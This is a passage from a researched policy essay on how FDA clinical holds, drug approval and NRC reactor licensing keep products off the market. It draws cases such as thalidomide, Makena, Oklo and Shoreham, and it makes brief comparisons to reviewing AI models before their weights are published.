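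Small trials miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in a hundred, a trial of 80 people has about a 45 percent chance of including no such injury. In a trial of 450 people, the chance is about 1 percent. In the MAGNITUDE trial, fewer than one percent of the enrolled patients had liver readings as bad as those of the patient who died. Each phase therefore serves as another review, with more evidence than the last and more people at risk.

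A hold also suits drug trials because sponsors can fix many of the usual defects. They can purify a batch, repeat an animal study, lower a dose or exclude the patients at greatest risk. If the defect is the drug itself, the sponsor can't fix it and may end development, as Rapt did.

Publishing an AI model's weights skips stages like those of a drug trial, because exposure can expand from a few testers to the general public in a day.

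### Complaints from sponsors and patients

When the FDA proposed to codify the clinical hold procedure in the 1980s, several commenters welcomed the idea, but others objected to both the grounds for holds and the process, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

One complaint is that the reasons arrive late. Goodwin's *Clinical Holds* (2020), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that the FDA has thirty days to give its detailed reasons, so the company is under pressure to learn as much as it can from the first telephone call. The FDA's defense is that it may need to stop a dangerous trial before anyone has time to write a full letter. That is convincing when a participant has just been hurt, but less so when the trial has not started, since nobody is in danger while the FDA writes.

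A more serious complaint is that reviewers use holds to get more time. Because a trial can begin if the FDA does not respond in time, a reviewer who has not finished has a reason to impose a hold. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA associate commissioner, told the Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on the twenty-ninth day, and that after several rounds "some trials never go off clinical hold." In March 2023, two members of Congress wrote a letter objecting to any use of holds by CBER to gain more time for review (Rep. Guthrie's office, 2023). The letter also cited an estimate that CBER was responsible for 90 percent of all FDA holds, which is hard to believe given that the Pink Sheet counted 115 by CBER and 380 by CDER in 2022.

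Peter Marks, then CBER's director, blamed the growing number of trials, inexperienced sponsors and applications with key information missing. He also mentioned his center's workload, partly conceding the complaint. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reports that a CBER official later credited a fall in the number of holds to earlier contact with sponsors, among other efforts.

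In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot program to spread out the work of reviewing early trials and speed up the process (FDA, 2026). The program pairs sponsors with qualified research institutions and lets them submit an application in parts, according to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*. If reviewers see each part as it becomes ready, fewer questions should come up at the end of the 30-day review.

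Holds are hardest on companies with little money. Intellia had about $670 million in cash and investments when its trials stopped, so it could afford to wait. Kiromic, a small developer of cancer treatments, badly needed money when it raised $40 million in a July 2021 share offering without disclosing FDA holds on two of its products. It later settled charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to BioWorld's *Cell therapy*. The public learns about individual holds mostly from the companies themselves, and the companies that most need to raise money have the strongest motive not to disclose them.

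A clinical hold also makes patients wait, sometimes for a treatment that turns out to be worth having. In 2021 the FDA halted trials of two gene therapies from the company bluebird bio after several participants developed a bone marrow disorder that can lead to leukemia. Clinical Leader (2024) reports that the FDA lifted the holds and approved both products in 2022, after its advisers decided that the benefits outweighed the cancer risk. Patients missed treatment during that assessment, but without it they would have taken a risk that nobody had yet measured properly.

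A sponsor that thinks the FDA is wrong will get little help from the courts. In December 2018 the agency put a partial hold on studies of tradipitant because it wanted a longer safety study in dogs before Vanda Pharmaceuticals tested the drug for a year in people with gastroparesis, a stomach disorder. Vanda sued, arguing in *Tradipitant Vanda Complaint* (2019) that the FDA had to show an "unreasonable risk" to participants or rely on a binding regulation, and had instead enforced a recommendation from non-binding guidance.

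The FDA offered to write a full explanation of the hold only after Vanda sued, and it asked the court to leave the hold in place in the meantime, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Doggone Shame for Vanda*. The judge ruled for the FDA on January 31, 2020, more than a year after the hold began. *Paw Shucks* (Koblitz, 2020) argues that the court deferred to the agency entirely. The usual argument for deference is that judges are poorly placed to decide how many months of dog studies are needed to show that a drug is safe enough for people, but that argument is weaker when the agency has not yet explained its decision.

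Suing may still prompt an agency to act. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued the FDA in November 2019, alleging that the agency had put its trials on hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later, though it might have done so without the lawsuit.

A company can also get a hold lifted by appealing within the FDA. Another partial hold limited Vanda to 90 doses of tradipitant in a motion sickness study. Vanda used the FDA's formal dispute procedure, and CDER's leadership agreed that motion sickness is a short-lived condition and that another six-month dog study was unnecessary, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*. That reasoning did not help Vanda with its original plan for gastroparesis, which is chronic. In April 2026 the company sued again over a partial hold on long-term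 gastroparesis studies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026).

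## How does drug approval keep a product off the market?

A drug trial can begin by default, but a new drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. If the FDA is slow, undecided or short of staff, the drug stays off the market. The company has to supply the evidence, which is often insufficient at first. In the best-known study of outcomes, the FDA initially turned down half of the applications, and about a quarter of all applications were never approved.

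### How silence stopped meaning consent

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required Massengill to test the syrup. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. Inspectors tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made.

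Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies file evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did not object within sixty days, the application took effect automatically. A similar rule now applies to starting a clinical trial.

The sixty-day default nearly let thalidomide into American pharmacies. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin. Merrell could start selling after sixty days unless she acted, so she told the company that its application was incomplete. She did so again each time it sent more information, which restarted the sixty days. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of those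 babies were American, although Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called research.

In 1962 Congress amended the law so that a new drug needed the FDA's actual approval, and its maker had to show that it was effective as well as safe. Older drugs had to meet the new standard too. According to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, applications already "effective" under the old law counted as "approved", but manufacturers had two years to provide evidence of effectiveness.

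Thalidomide is a weak argument for the effectiveness requirement, because the drug worked as a sedative and the FDA could already consider its safety. Public alarm over it helped pass a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years investigating overpriced and ineffective drugs. The case is a much better argument for changing the default, since under the old rule a less persistent reviewer could have let the drug onto the market by doing nothing.

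### What the applicant has to prove

The current statute, in govinfo's *Title 21*, requires an application to include full study reports, the drug's ingredients, how the company makes it and the proposed label. The FDA must refuse the application if the evidence of safety is weak, if the manufacturing methods cannot preserve the drug's strength and purity, if the label is misleading, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug works. In OpenJurist's *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court considered a drug called Cothyrobal that the FDA had refused for lack of substantial evidence that it worked.

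"Substantial evidence" here means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Under eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, a well-controlled study must compare the drug with something, such as a placebo, a different dose or an established treatment. Researchers usually assign patients to the groups at random, and they take steps such as blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. Comparison with past patients is mostly for special cases, such as a cancer that is nearly always fatal.

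These rules exist because many patients get better without treatment, and doctors who hope that a drug works tend to see improvement. Uncontrolled studies can't rule out either explanation, so the regulation does not accept them as the only basis for a claim that a drug works.

Safety has no comparable definition and would be hard to define that way, because almost every useful drug harms somebody. The FDA weighs risks against benefits, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would never accept in a headache pill. The regulation also requires the agency to use scientific judgment about how much evidence each drug needs. The standard for approval can therefore change considerably without a change in the statute, even though the ban on unapproved sales is absolute.

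### A deadline with no power to approve

In practice the FDA replaces the statute's 180 days with a timetable that dates from 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, says that in the late 1980s the median review took 29 months and more than 70 percent of new medicines went on sale abroad first.

The FDA first has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it then aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. A standard review therefore takes about a year from the day the application arrives.

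The FDA mostly meets these goals. For fiscal year 2025, it reported meeting 8 of its 10 review goals so far, with a perfect record on new active ingredients and new biological products, though 1,672 submissions of all kinds were still under review. This may now be harder to sustain. In November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies after losing much of its staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its authority to collect the fees also expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it (FDA, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act Review Goals Summary*).

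A drug is not approved automatically when the FDA misses its review deadline, but the delay may embarrass the agency, and there is some evidence that deadlines affect its decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, a deadline can weaken a review even when missing it has no legal consequence.

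### After a complete response letter

In November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Akeso and Summit Therapeutics. Summit had compared the drug plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone in patients whose cancer had grown despite an earlier targeted drug (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*). Adding ivonescimab delayed progression or death by more than two months. The gain in overall survival narrowly missed statistical significance, and the FDA decided that slower progression was not enough by itself.

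The complete response letter, which tells a company that the FDA won't approve its application in its present form, is not legally a final refusal. Under the eCFR, the letter lists the deficiencies and, when possible, recommends ways to fix them. The applicant can then resubmit, withdraw or ask for a hearing. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn, but it must first warn the company and grant any reasonable request for more time.

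A resubmission must address every deficiency in the letter. The FDA then aims to finish its review within two or six months, depending on how it classifies the resubmission. The law does not limit the number of attempts. In July 2026 the Chinese company Hengrui announced the third rejection of its cancer drug combination, according to Fierce Biotech. The first two rejections, in 2024 and 2025, largely concerned inspections of Hengrui's factory.

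A company that thinks the FDA is wrong can request a hearing. The agency then has 60 days, unless the two sides agree on another date, to either approve the drug or formally propose to refuse it and offer the hearing. The company can go to a federal appeals court only after the FDA issues a formal order refusing approval, and it then has 60 days to file. The court must accept the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The drug stays off the market during the case unless the court orders otherwise.

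Vanda Pharmaceuticals, which also sued over clinical holds, is one of the few companies to challenge a refusal in court. In 2019 the FDA declined to approve its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag. Vanda asked for a hearing, and the agency refused approval without holding one. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Vanda had raised real factual disputes and that the FDA could not reject the application without a hearing. After six years, Vanda had won another chance to argue its case but still could not sell the drug for jet lag, and most companies would do better to spend that time running another trial.

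### How many applications succeed

The standard figures come from a 2014 *JAMA* study by Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA, which followed 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 on the first attempt and another 71 after one or more resubmissions, for a total of 222, or 73.5 percent. For those 71, the median delay after the first failure was 435 days. The remaining 80 applications had not won approval by the end of the study.

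The FDA had found fault with the evidence of effectiveness for 76 percent of the drugs that never won approval, but for only 39 percent of those that eventually did. It had raised safety problems about equally often in both groups, in just over half of cases. A company can often deal with a safety concern through a warning, a lower dose or more data, but it usually cannot fix a drug that does not work.

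European data support the same conclusion. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* examined 330 applications that companies withdrew from the European Medicines Agency between 2006 and 2024. In 87 percent of cases, the agency's expert committee had not recommended approval because the applicant had not convincingly shown that benefits outweighed risks. Doubts about effectiveness made up a third of all objections.

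More recent American figures look better than those of Sacks and colleagues, partly because they leave out every application that failed. The FDA's drug center says that it approved 50 new drugs in 2024, 37 of them (74 percent) on the first attempt. Measured the same way, the figure for the older sample is 68 percent (151 of 222), so the improvement is modest.

### What companies said, and what the letters said

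For decades the FDA did not publish complete response letters for drugs it had not approved, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account. The FDA says a 2015 analysis by its researchers found that companies' announcements left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had called for a new trial, companies did not mention it about 40 percent of the time.

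BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes a company that kept complaining it did not know what the FDA wanted. The complete response letter (CRL) and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency showed that the FDA's position had been clear and consistent.

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. Eglovitch (2025) notes in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned products the FDA later approved, and that most were already public. Because every company in the batch had managed to fix its problem, the letters are a poor guide to why some drugs never get approved.

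Two months later the FDA released 89 letters about rejected products and promised to publish new ones soon after issuing them. A lawyer quoted by RAPS was concerned that this might break the agency's own disclosure rules. The FDA stopped publishing in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company filed a petition, and resumed in July with 14 letters. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause, but by December 2 the ivonescimab letter was on the FDA's website.

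So was the second letter to Capricor Therapeutics, about a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In *Five-ish Lessons From The Latest CRLs*, Hobbs (2026) treats both refusals as cases in which a company met the main goal of its trial but was still refused approval. Summit had told investors in May 2025 that the FDA considered a survival benefit necessary. Its later announcement stressed that no approved treatment for these patients had shown such a benefit, which made it sound as though the agency had raised the standard. Hobbs thinks the agency's warnings are usually easy to see.

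Publishing the letters can also help other companies avoid the same mistakes. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, reports that a group of experts regards refusals as a source of regulatory knowledge and wants the FDA to improve how it discloses them. The letters are an unreliable source of that knowledge while their release depends on one agency's changing policy.

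### One trial instead of two

The FDA long expected two well-controlled trials before it would approve a drug, because a single positive result may be due to chance. Since 1997 the statute has let it accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence". This exception has become common practice. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. By December 2026 the trade press was treating a single trial as the FDA's standard, for example in Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

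The FDA has relaxed its demands further for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for a large trial. In 2025 it introduced principles on what can count as substantial evidence for very rare genetic diseases. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on individually tailored treatments, such as gene editing, for cases where randomized trials are not feasible. In October it said it would "reimagine" its regulation of rare disease drugs, according to Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*.

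Other routes shorten the review without reducing the evidence required. Priority review cuts the FDA's target time for a decision from ten months to six. A voucher program that began in 2025 promised selected companies a decision within one or two months, but Liu reports that the agency had quietly shelved it by November 2026.

*Accelerated approval* lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a later trial. Regular approvals can also rest on surrogates. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals, for new uses of existing drugs, that rested on surrogates. This helps explain why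 Summit felt unfairly treated. The FDA has often approved drugs without proof that they extend life, and companies can't always predict when it will require that proof.

### Does the ban cost more than it saves?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 amendments in a 1973 article, "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation". The number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from about 40 before the amendments to about 16 after them. Peltzman used pre-1962 data to estimate how many new drugs companies would introduce in a market of a given size, then projected that estimate forward. The projection showed no decline, so he attributed the actual decline to the amendments.

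A loss of new drugs might be acceptable if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this with sales data. If doctors before 1962 had often been misled into prescribing worthless drugs, they should have stopped once they found out, and demand for new drugs should have dropped off more sharply in those years than later. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the net harm to consumers from the amendments equaled that of a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

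Both halves of the argument have weaknesses. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and later researchers found that the productivity of pharmaceutical research had also fallen in Britain, though by less than in the United States, so some of the decline probably had other causes. The sales test also assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, which supporters of controlled trials deny. The FDA reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years. In one case on Justia, the maker of drugs containing a citrus extract submitted no controlled studies, and the FDA withdrew its approvals.

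Peltzman's argument about delay has held up better. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than patients whom a bad drug has injured, so officials have more reason to fear approving too soon than approving too late. The 29-month reviews of the late 1980s fit his argument. They also show that understaffing caused part of the delay, and Congress could reduce understaffing without dropping the approval requirement.

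Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that because the FDA could refuse approval, companies ran large controlled trials that they would otherwise have had little reason to pay for. The agency's rules also shaped how researchers around the world test drugs, including the division of trials into phases. The approval requirement can increase sales as well as prevent them, because approval gives doctors and patients grounds to trust a drug they can't evaluate themselves.

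Peltzman's calculation leaves out most of this, since it puts no value on knowledge that would not have existed without the law. Carpenter does not show that the FDA demands the right amount of evidence. The number of new drugs doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how many there would have been under a looser rule. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* gives an average of 25 approvals a year in 2000–2010 and about 50 in 2018–2024, more than before the 1962 law, but some of the recent increase may reflect the FDA's willingness to accept fewer studies. On the evidence so far, Carpenter better explains why the ban produces reliable drugs, while Peltzman gives the better warning about the harm a slow reviewer does.

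### What makes the ban workable

A ban on unapproved sales needs a test that both regulators and companies accept. Hardly anyone disputes that a randomized, controlled trial is the right way to find out whether a drug works, though companies may dispute what a particular trial shows. Researchers also need an outcome they can count, such as months of survival or the number of heart attacks. The dispute over ivonescimab was narrow because everyone agreed on the figures and differed only over which ones mattered. Evaluators of AI models have no test with comparable standing, and they cannot count many of the harms that concern them because those harms have never happened.

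The FDA also depends on controlling supply. Drugs come from registered factories and mostly reach patients through pharmacies, so inspectors can find them, as they found Massengill's syrup. This control is incomplete, because doctors may generally prescribe a drug approved for one disease to treat others. A published AI model has no such supply chain to inspect.

Finally, the FDA can correct a mistaken approval by withdrawing it. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, but may not delegate that power. Otherwise, the agency must first give the company notice and the chance of a hearing. The case of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long this can take.

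The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early, 37 percent of those given the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those given a placebo. The agency treated later delivery as a surrogate for healthier babies and required a second trial to confirm the benefit. That trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its 2019 results showed that Makena had neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health.

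The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The manufacturer, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. On April 6, 2023, the Commissioner and the agency's chief scientist withdrew the approval, and distributing the drug became unlawful that day. By then, doctors had been prescribing it for twelve years, including four after the second trial failed.

A drug stays off the market for as long as its approval is delayed, but once approved, it stays on sale through any delay in the confirmatory trial or in withdrawing the approval. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA slightly more power to limit these later delays. The agency can now require a company to have the trial under way before granting accelerated approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing the approval if the trial fails.

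## How does nuclear licensing keep a reactor from running?

As with a new drug, nobody may start a nuclear reactor until a regulator approves it, however long that takes. The main difference is that the FDA judges a finished drug, whereas the NRC must also approve a reactor's construction before it begins. Under the NRC's older procedure, a company can get permission to build, spend billions of dollars and still fail to get permission to operate. The NRC rarely refuses an application outright, and when it does, the applicant can usually try again.

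### The ban and the finding that lifts it

*42 U.S.C. § 2131*, part of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, makes it unlawful to manufacture, acquire, possess or use a reactor without a licence, with an exception for military purposes. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2282*, the penalty is up to $100,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. This ban is wider than the one on unapproved drugs, which mainly targets sales. A ban on possession is practical for reactors because there are few of them and nobody can copy one. The same rule for AI weights would cover everyone who had downloaded the file.

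The amended *Atomic Energy Act* (2025) requires a licence applicant to supply enough information for the NRC to find that the reactor will adequately protect public health and safety. The NRC usually describes this standard as "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which means less than certainty. The Act does not define adequate protection. The NRC specifies what it requires through detailed rules on matters such as cooling and emergency planning, and uses judgment on matters the rules don't cover.

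An applicant for a reactor license has to describe the accidents that could credibly happen, calculate their effects, and show which equipment would prevent or contain them. The NRC cannot ask for a trial that counts injuries, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to observe and too harmful to cause deliberately. In this respect nuclear licensing is a closer precedent for AI models than drug approval, because it forbids products over harms that mostly have not happened. But reactor engineers can base their calculations on well-tested physics, and AI evaluators have nothing comparable.

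### Three routes to a licence

The oldest route, in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, has two steps. The company first obtains a construction permit, which can be based on a preliminary design, and later applies for an operating licence for the plant it has built. The company can start building early, but some of the hardest safety questions remain unresolved until it has spent most of the money.

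Part 52 offers a combined licence that covers both construction and operation. The application must contain the complete design and everything the NRC needs to know about the site. The licence lists inspections and tests, along with the criteria the finished plant must meet, and the plant may not operate until the NRC finds that it has met them. The NRC announces the planned fuel loading at least 180 days ahead. Anyone who then wants a hearing must show that the plant has not met, or will not meet, one of the criteria. The hearing is therefore about whether the company built what it promised, because the NRC has already decided whether the design is safe.

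Both sets of rules suit large water-cooled reactors best (Orrick, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026), and in 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would fit other designs. Those rules, known as Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Part 53 is optional and relies more on analysis of a design's particular risks than on fixed requirements. In July, the NRC proposed further changes in a 553-page document (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). Part 53 and the July proposal both keep the ban on running a reactor without a licence.

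### Staff, judges and outside experts

NRC staff first check whether an application is complete enough to review. If it is, they send written questions, examine the company's internal documents, hold public meetings and publish a safety evaluation. The agency also studies the environmental effects, because issuing a reactor licence is a federal action under NEPA.

The Act requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. People with a stake in the outcome, such as neighbors, can also contest a licence before a board of administrative judges. These contested hearings have long drawn complaints about delay. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) predicted that two court rulings would worsen what it called a "licensing logjam". In one case, people living near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor had partly melted in 1979, wanted a hearing before the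 NRC let the owner release radioactive gas. The court held that the NRC had to grant a hearing on request before changing any licence, even if it saw no significant hazard. Congress later relaxed that requirement for changes that the NRC judged to pose no significant hazard.

In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Hearings used to start only after the staff had completed their technical review. Under the new rule, they start as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection for argument, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

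The Act also created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that reports to the NRC on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. The committee cannot veto a licence, but its reports on applications go into the public record, so commissioners who reject its advice do so openly. It has more influence than the EPA has in environmental review, because the NRC must make a safety finding before a reactor can run, and a serious technical objection makes that finding harder to defend.

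The role of the NRC's advisory committee is now shrinking. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, counts 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review and gives December 17 as the deadline for public comments. The change could save time on routine cases, but outside experts are useful partly because they may notice when a case that looks routine is not.

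### Byron: a refusal without a known defect

In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let Commonwealth Edison operate two reactors near Rockford, Illinois, although nobody had found a serious defect in them. The appeal decision, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793*, recounts the case. The utility had left its contractors to run their own quality inspections, much as aviation regulators leave some checks to manufacturers. In early 1982 an NRC team found faults in how the contractors had tested and certified their inspectors. This put the inspectors' competence in doubt, so they might have missed serious construction defects.

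Commonwealth Edison responded with a program of repeat inspections. Properly certified inspectors rechecked the first 90 days of work by a sample of the earlier inspectors, wherever they could still reach it. An earlier inspector passed if the recheck agreed with at least 95 percent of their decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions, and at least 90 percent of their decisions on welds, which inspectors judged by eye.

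The licensing board ruled before the final results were ready. Staff of the NRC (1984) noted in a proposed decision that the utility had won seven of the eight disputed issues but had not met its burden of proof on quality assurance. In May an appeal board agreed that the evidence did not yet justify a licence, but held that the licensing board should have waited for the full results. It sent the case back for another hearing.

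According to evidence at that hearing, every sampled inspector from the contractors in question passed on objective matters, though five failed on welds in their first three months. Engineers concluded that none of the mistakes they evaluated affected safety. In October the licensing board reversed its refusal and authorized the licences, and the appeal board upheld that decision in December. The utility had fixed the problem in nine months, and the licensing board's first finding had been reasonable on the evidence available in January.

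The evidence for the remedy had weaknesses. The engineers came from Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed the plant. Inspectors could not repeat more than half of one testing laboratory's checks, mostly of concrete and soil. A witness for local opponents argued that new inspectors are unusually attentive, so a sample of their first 90 days would make them look better than they were. William Forney, an NRC inspector, pointed out that the absence of missed defects might be due to good builders as much as good inspectors. Similarly, a safety test may find no problems in an AI model because the model is safe or because the testers missed something.

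### Oklo: a refusal for missing information

Oklo, a California company, applied in March 2020 to build and operate a small reactor called Aurora at the Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) explains why the agency rejected the application. Oklo maintained that the reactor needed no safety-grade equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. The NRC wanted to know how the company had reached that conclusion and how it had chosen the worst accident that could credibly happen.

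The staff accepted the application in June 2020, although they could have rejected it at the start, and set aside five months to fill the gaps before a full review. Oklo answered written questions in October, but not in enough detail. In December it asked the staff to pause. The following July it submitted two reports on its general methods, which the staff considered too conceptual to review. The staff listed what was missing and held three more public meetings, but found nothing substantial in the revised reports.

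The NRC denied the application on January 6, 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo filed it. The agency made no finding about the design's safety, as World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* notes. Oklo could submit a fuller application or, according to the NRC's *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application* (2022), demand a hearing on the denial.

Applicants must prove their case, so missing information was enough to justify refusal. The delay is harder to defend, because the staff had identified the main gaps by June 2020. Oklo caused some of the delay by requesting a pause that took up about half of the review. Still, a firm early rejection might have served both sides better than the special procedure the staff devised to help.

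### Shoreham: approval that came too late

The most expensive failure was the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, which eventually got its licence. The Long Island Power Authority's *Shoreham nuclear plant construction completed* gives an original estimate of $65 million and a final cost of nearly $5.5 billion. The Long Island Lighting Company finished the plant in 1984, ten years late, and the NRC licensed it the next year for tests at up to 5 percent of full power.

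NRC rules required state and local governments to take part in emergency planning. New York State and Suffolk County refused, arguing that people could not safely leave the area after an accident. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let a utility write its own plan, on the assumption that officials would cooperate in a real emergency. By then the company was in financial trouble. In 1988 it agreed to hand the plant to the state for $1 in return for higher electricity rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

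The NRC voted 4–0 in April 1989 to grant Shoreham a full-power licence, when the company's shareholders had yet to vote on a deal to scrap the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The plant never supplied electricity. The 1988 agreement put decommissioning costs at more than $400 million, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* gives a later estimate of nearly $1 billion.

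Long Island's geography was as obvious in 1965, when the company first planned the plant, as it was in 1984, so an early ruling on evacuation could have saved most of the money. The late ruling also put pressure on the NRC, which relaxed its rule while a finished plant stood idle. Companies can now settle such questions earlier by applying for an early site permit, which covers a site's safety, environmental impact and emergency planning. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, already held one for its Clinch River site before it applied to build there, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). An AI developer is in a similar position to Shoreham's owner if it has already paid to train a model before the first outside review.

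### Faster reviews since 2024

When Oklo applied, the NRC aimed to finish such reviews within 36 months. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to work faster, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025, called for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months. If the NRC misses the deadline, the reactor remains unlicensed. The order proposed to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect from applicants, so the agency would lose money by running late. Because the fees are hourly, slow reviews are also expensive for applicants. The ADVANCE Act lowered the fees for advanced reactors.

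In March 2026 the NRC approved TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC had planned a 27-month review, but POWER reports that the staff completed their technical work in less than 18 months. TVA received its permit for Clinch River in September, and the NRC approved the chemical company Dow's Long Mott plant in Texas in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

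| Plant | Application | Construction permit | Time from filing | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 months | Began April 2026 |
| Clinch River | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 months | No date announced |
| Long Mott | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 months | Dow has not decided |

The NRC reports shorter times, 14 months for Clinch River and 18 for Long Mott, because it counts from the start of its formal review. All three permits are for construction, so each plant still needs an operating licence before it can run. That licensing decision will be the hardest test of the faster schedule, and the NRC has not yet made it for any of these reactors.

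The Energy Department offers another route for test reactors. In August 2025 it chose 11 projects for a pilot program that aimed to have at least three reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reported the third on July 2. Five had reached criticality by early August, including a low-power reactor from Oklo, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). Developers agree on the safety requirements with the department, then submit preliminary and final safety analyses, much as they would for the NRC.

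The Energy Department, however, promotes nuclear power and had a presidential target to meet. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s largely because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. The Energy Department's judgment may now also affect commercial plants, because a final rule the NRC issued in October 2026 lets companies use an earlier authorization by the department or the military as evidence that the same design is safe. This avoids repeating good work, but an error in the first review could more easily survive the second.

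### Did strict licensing buy safety or prevent construction?

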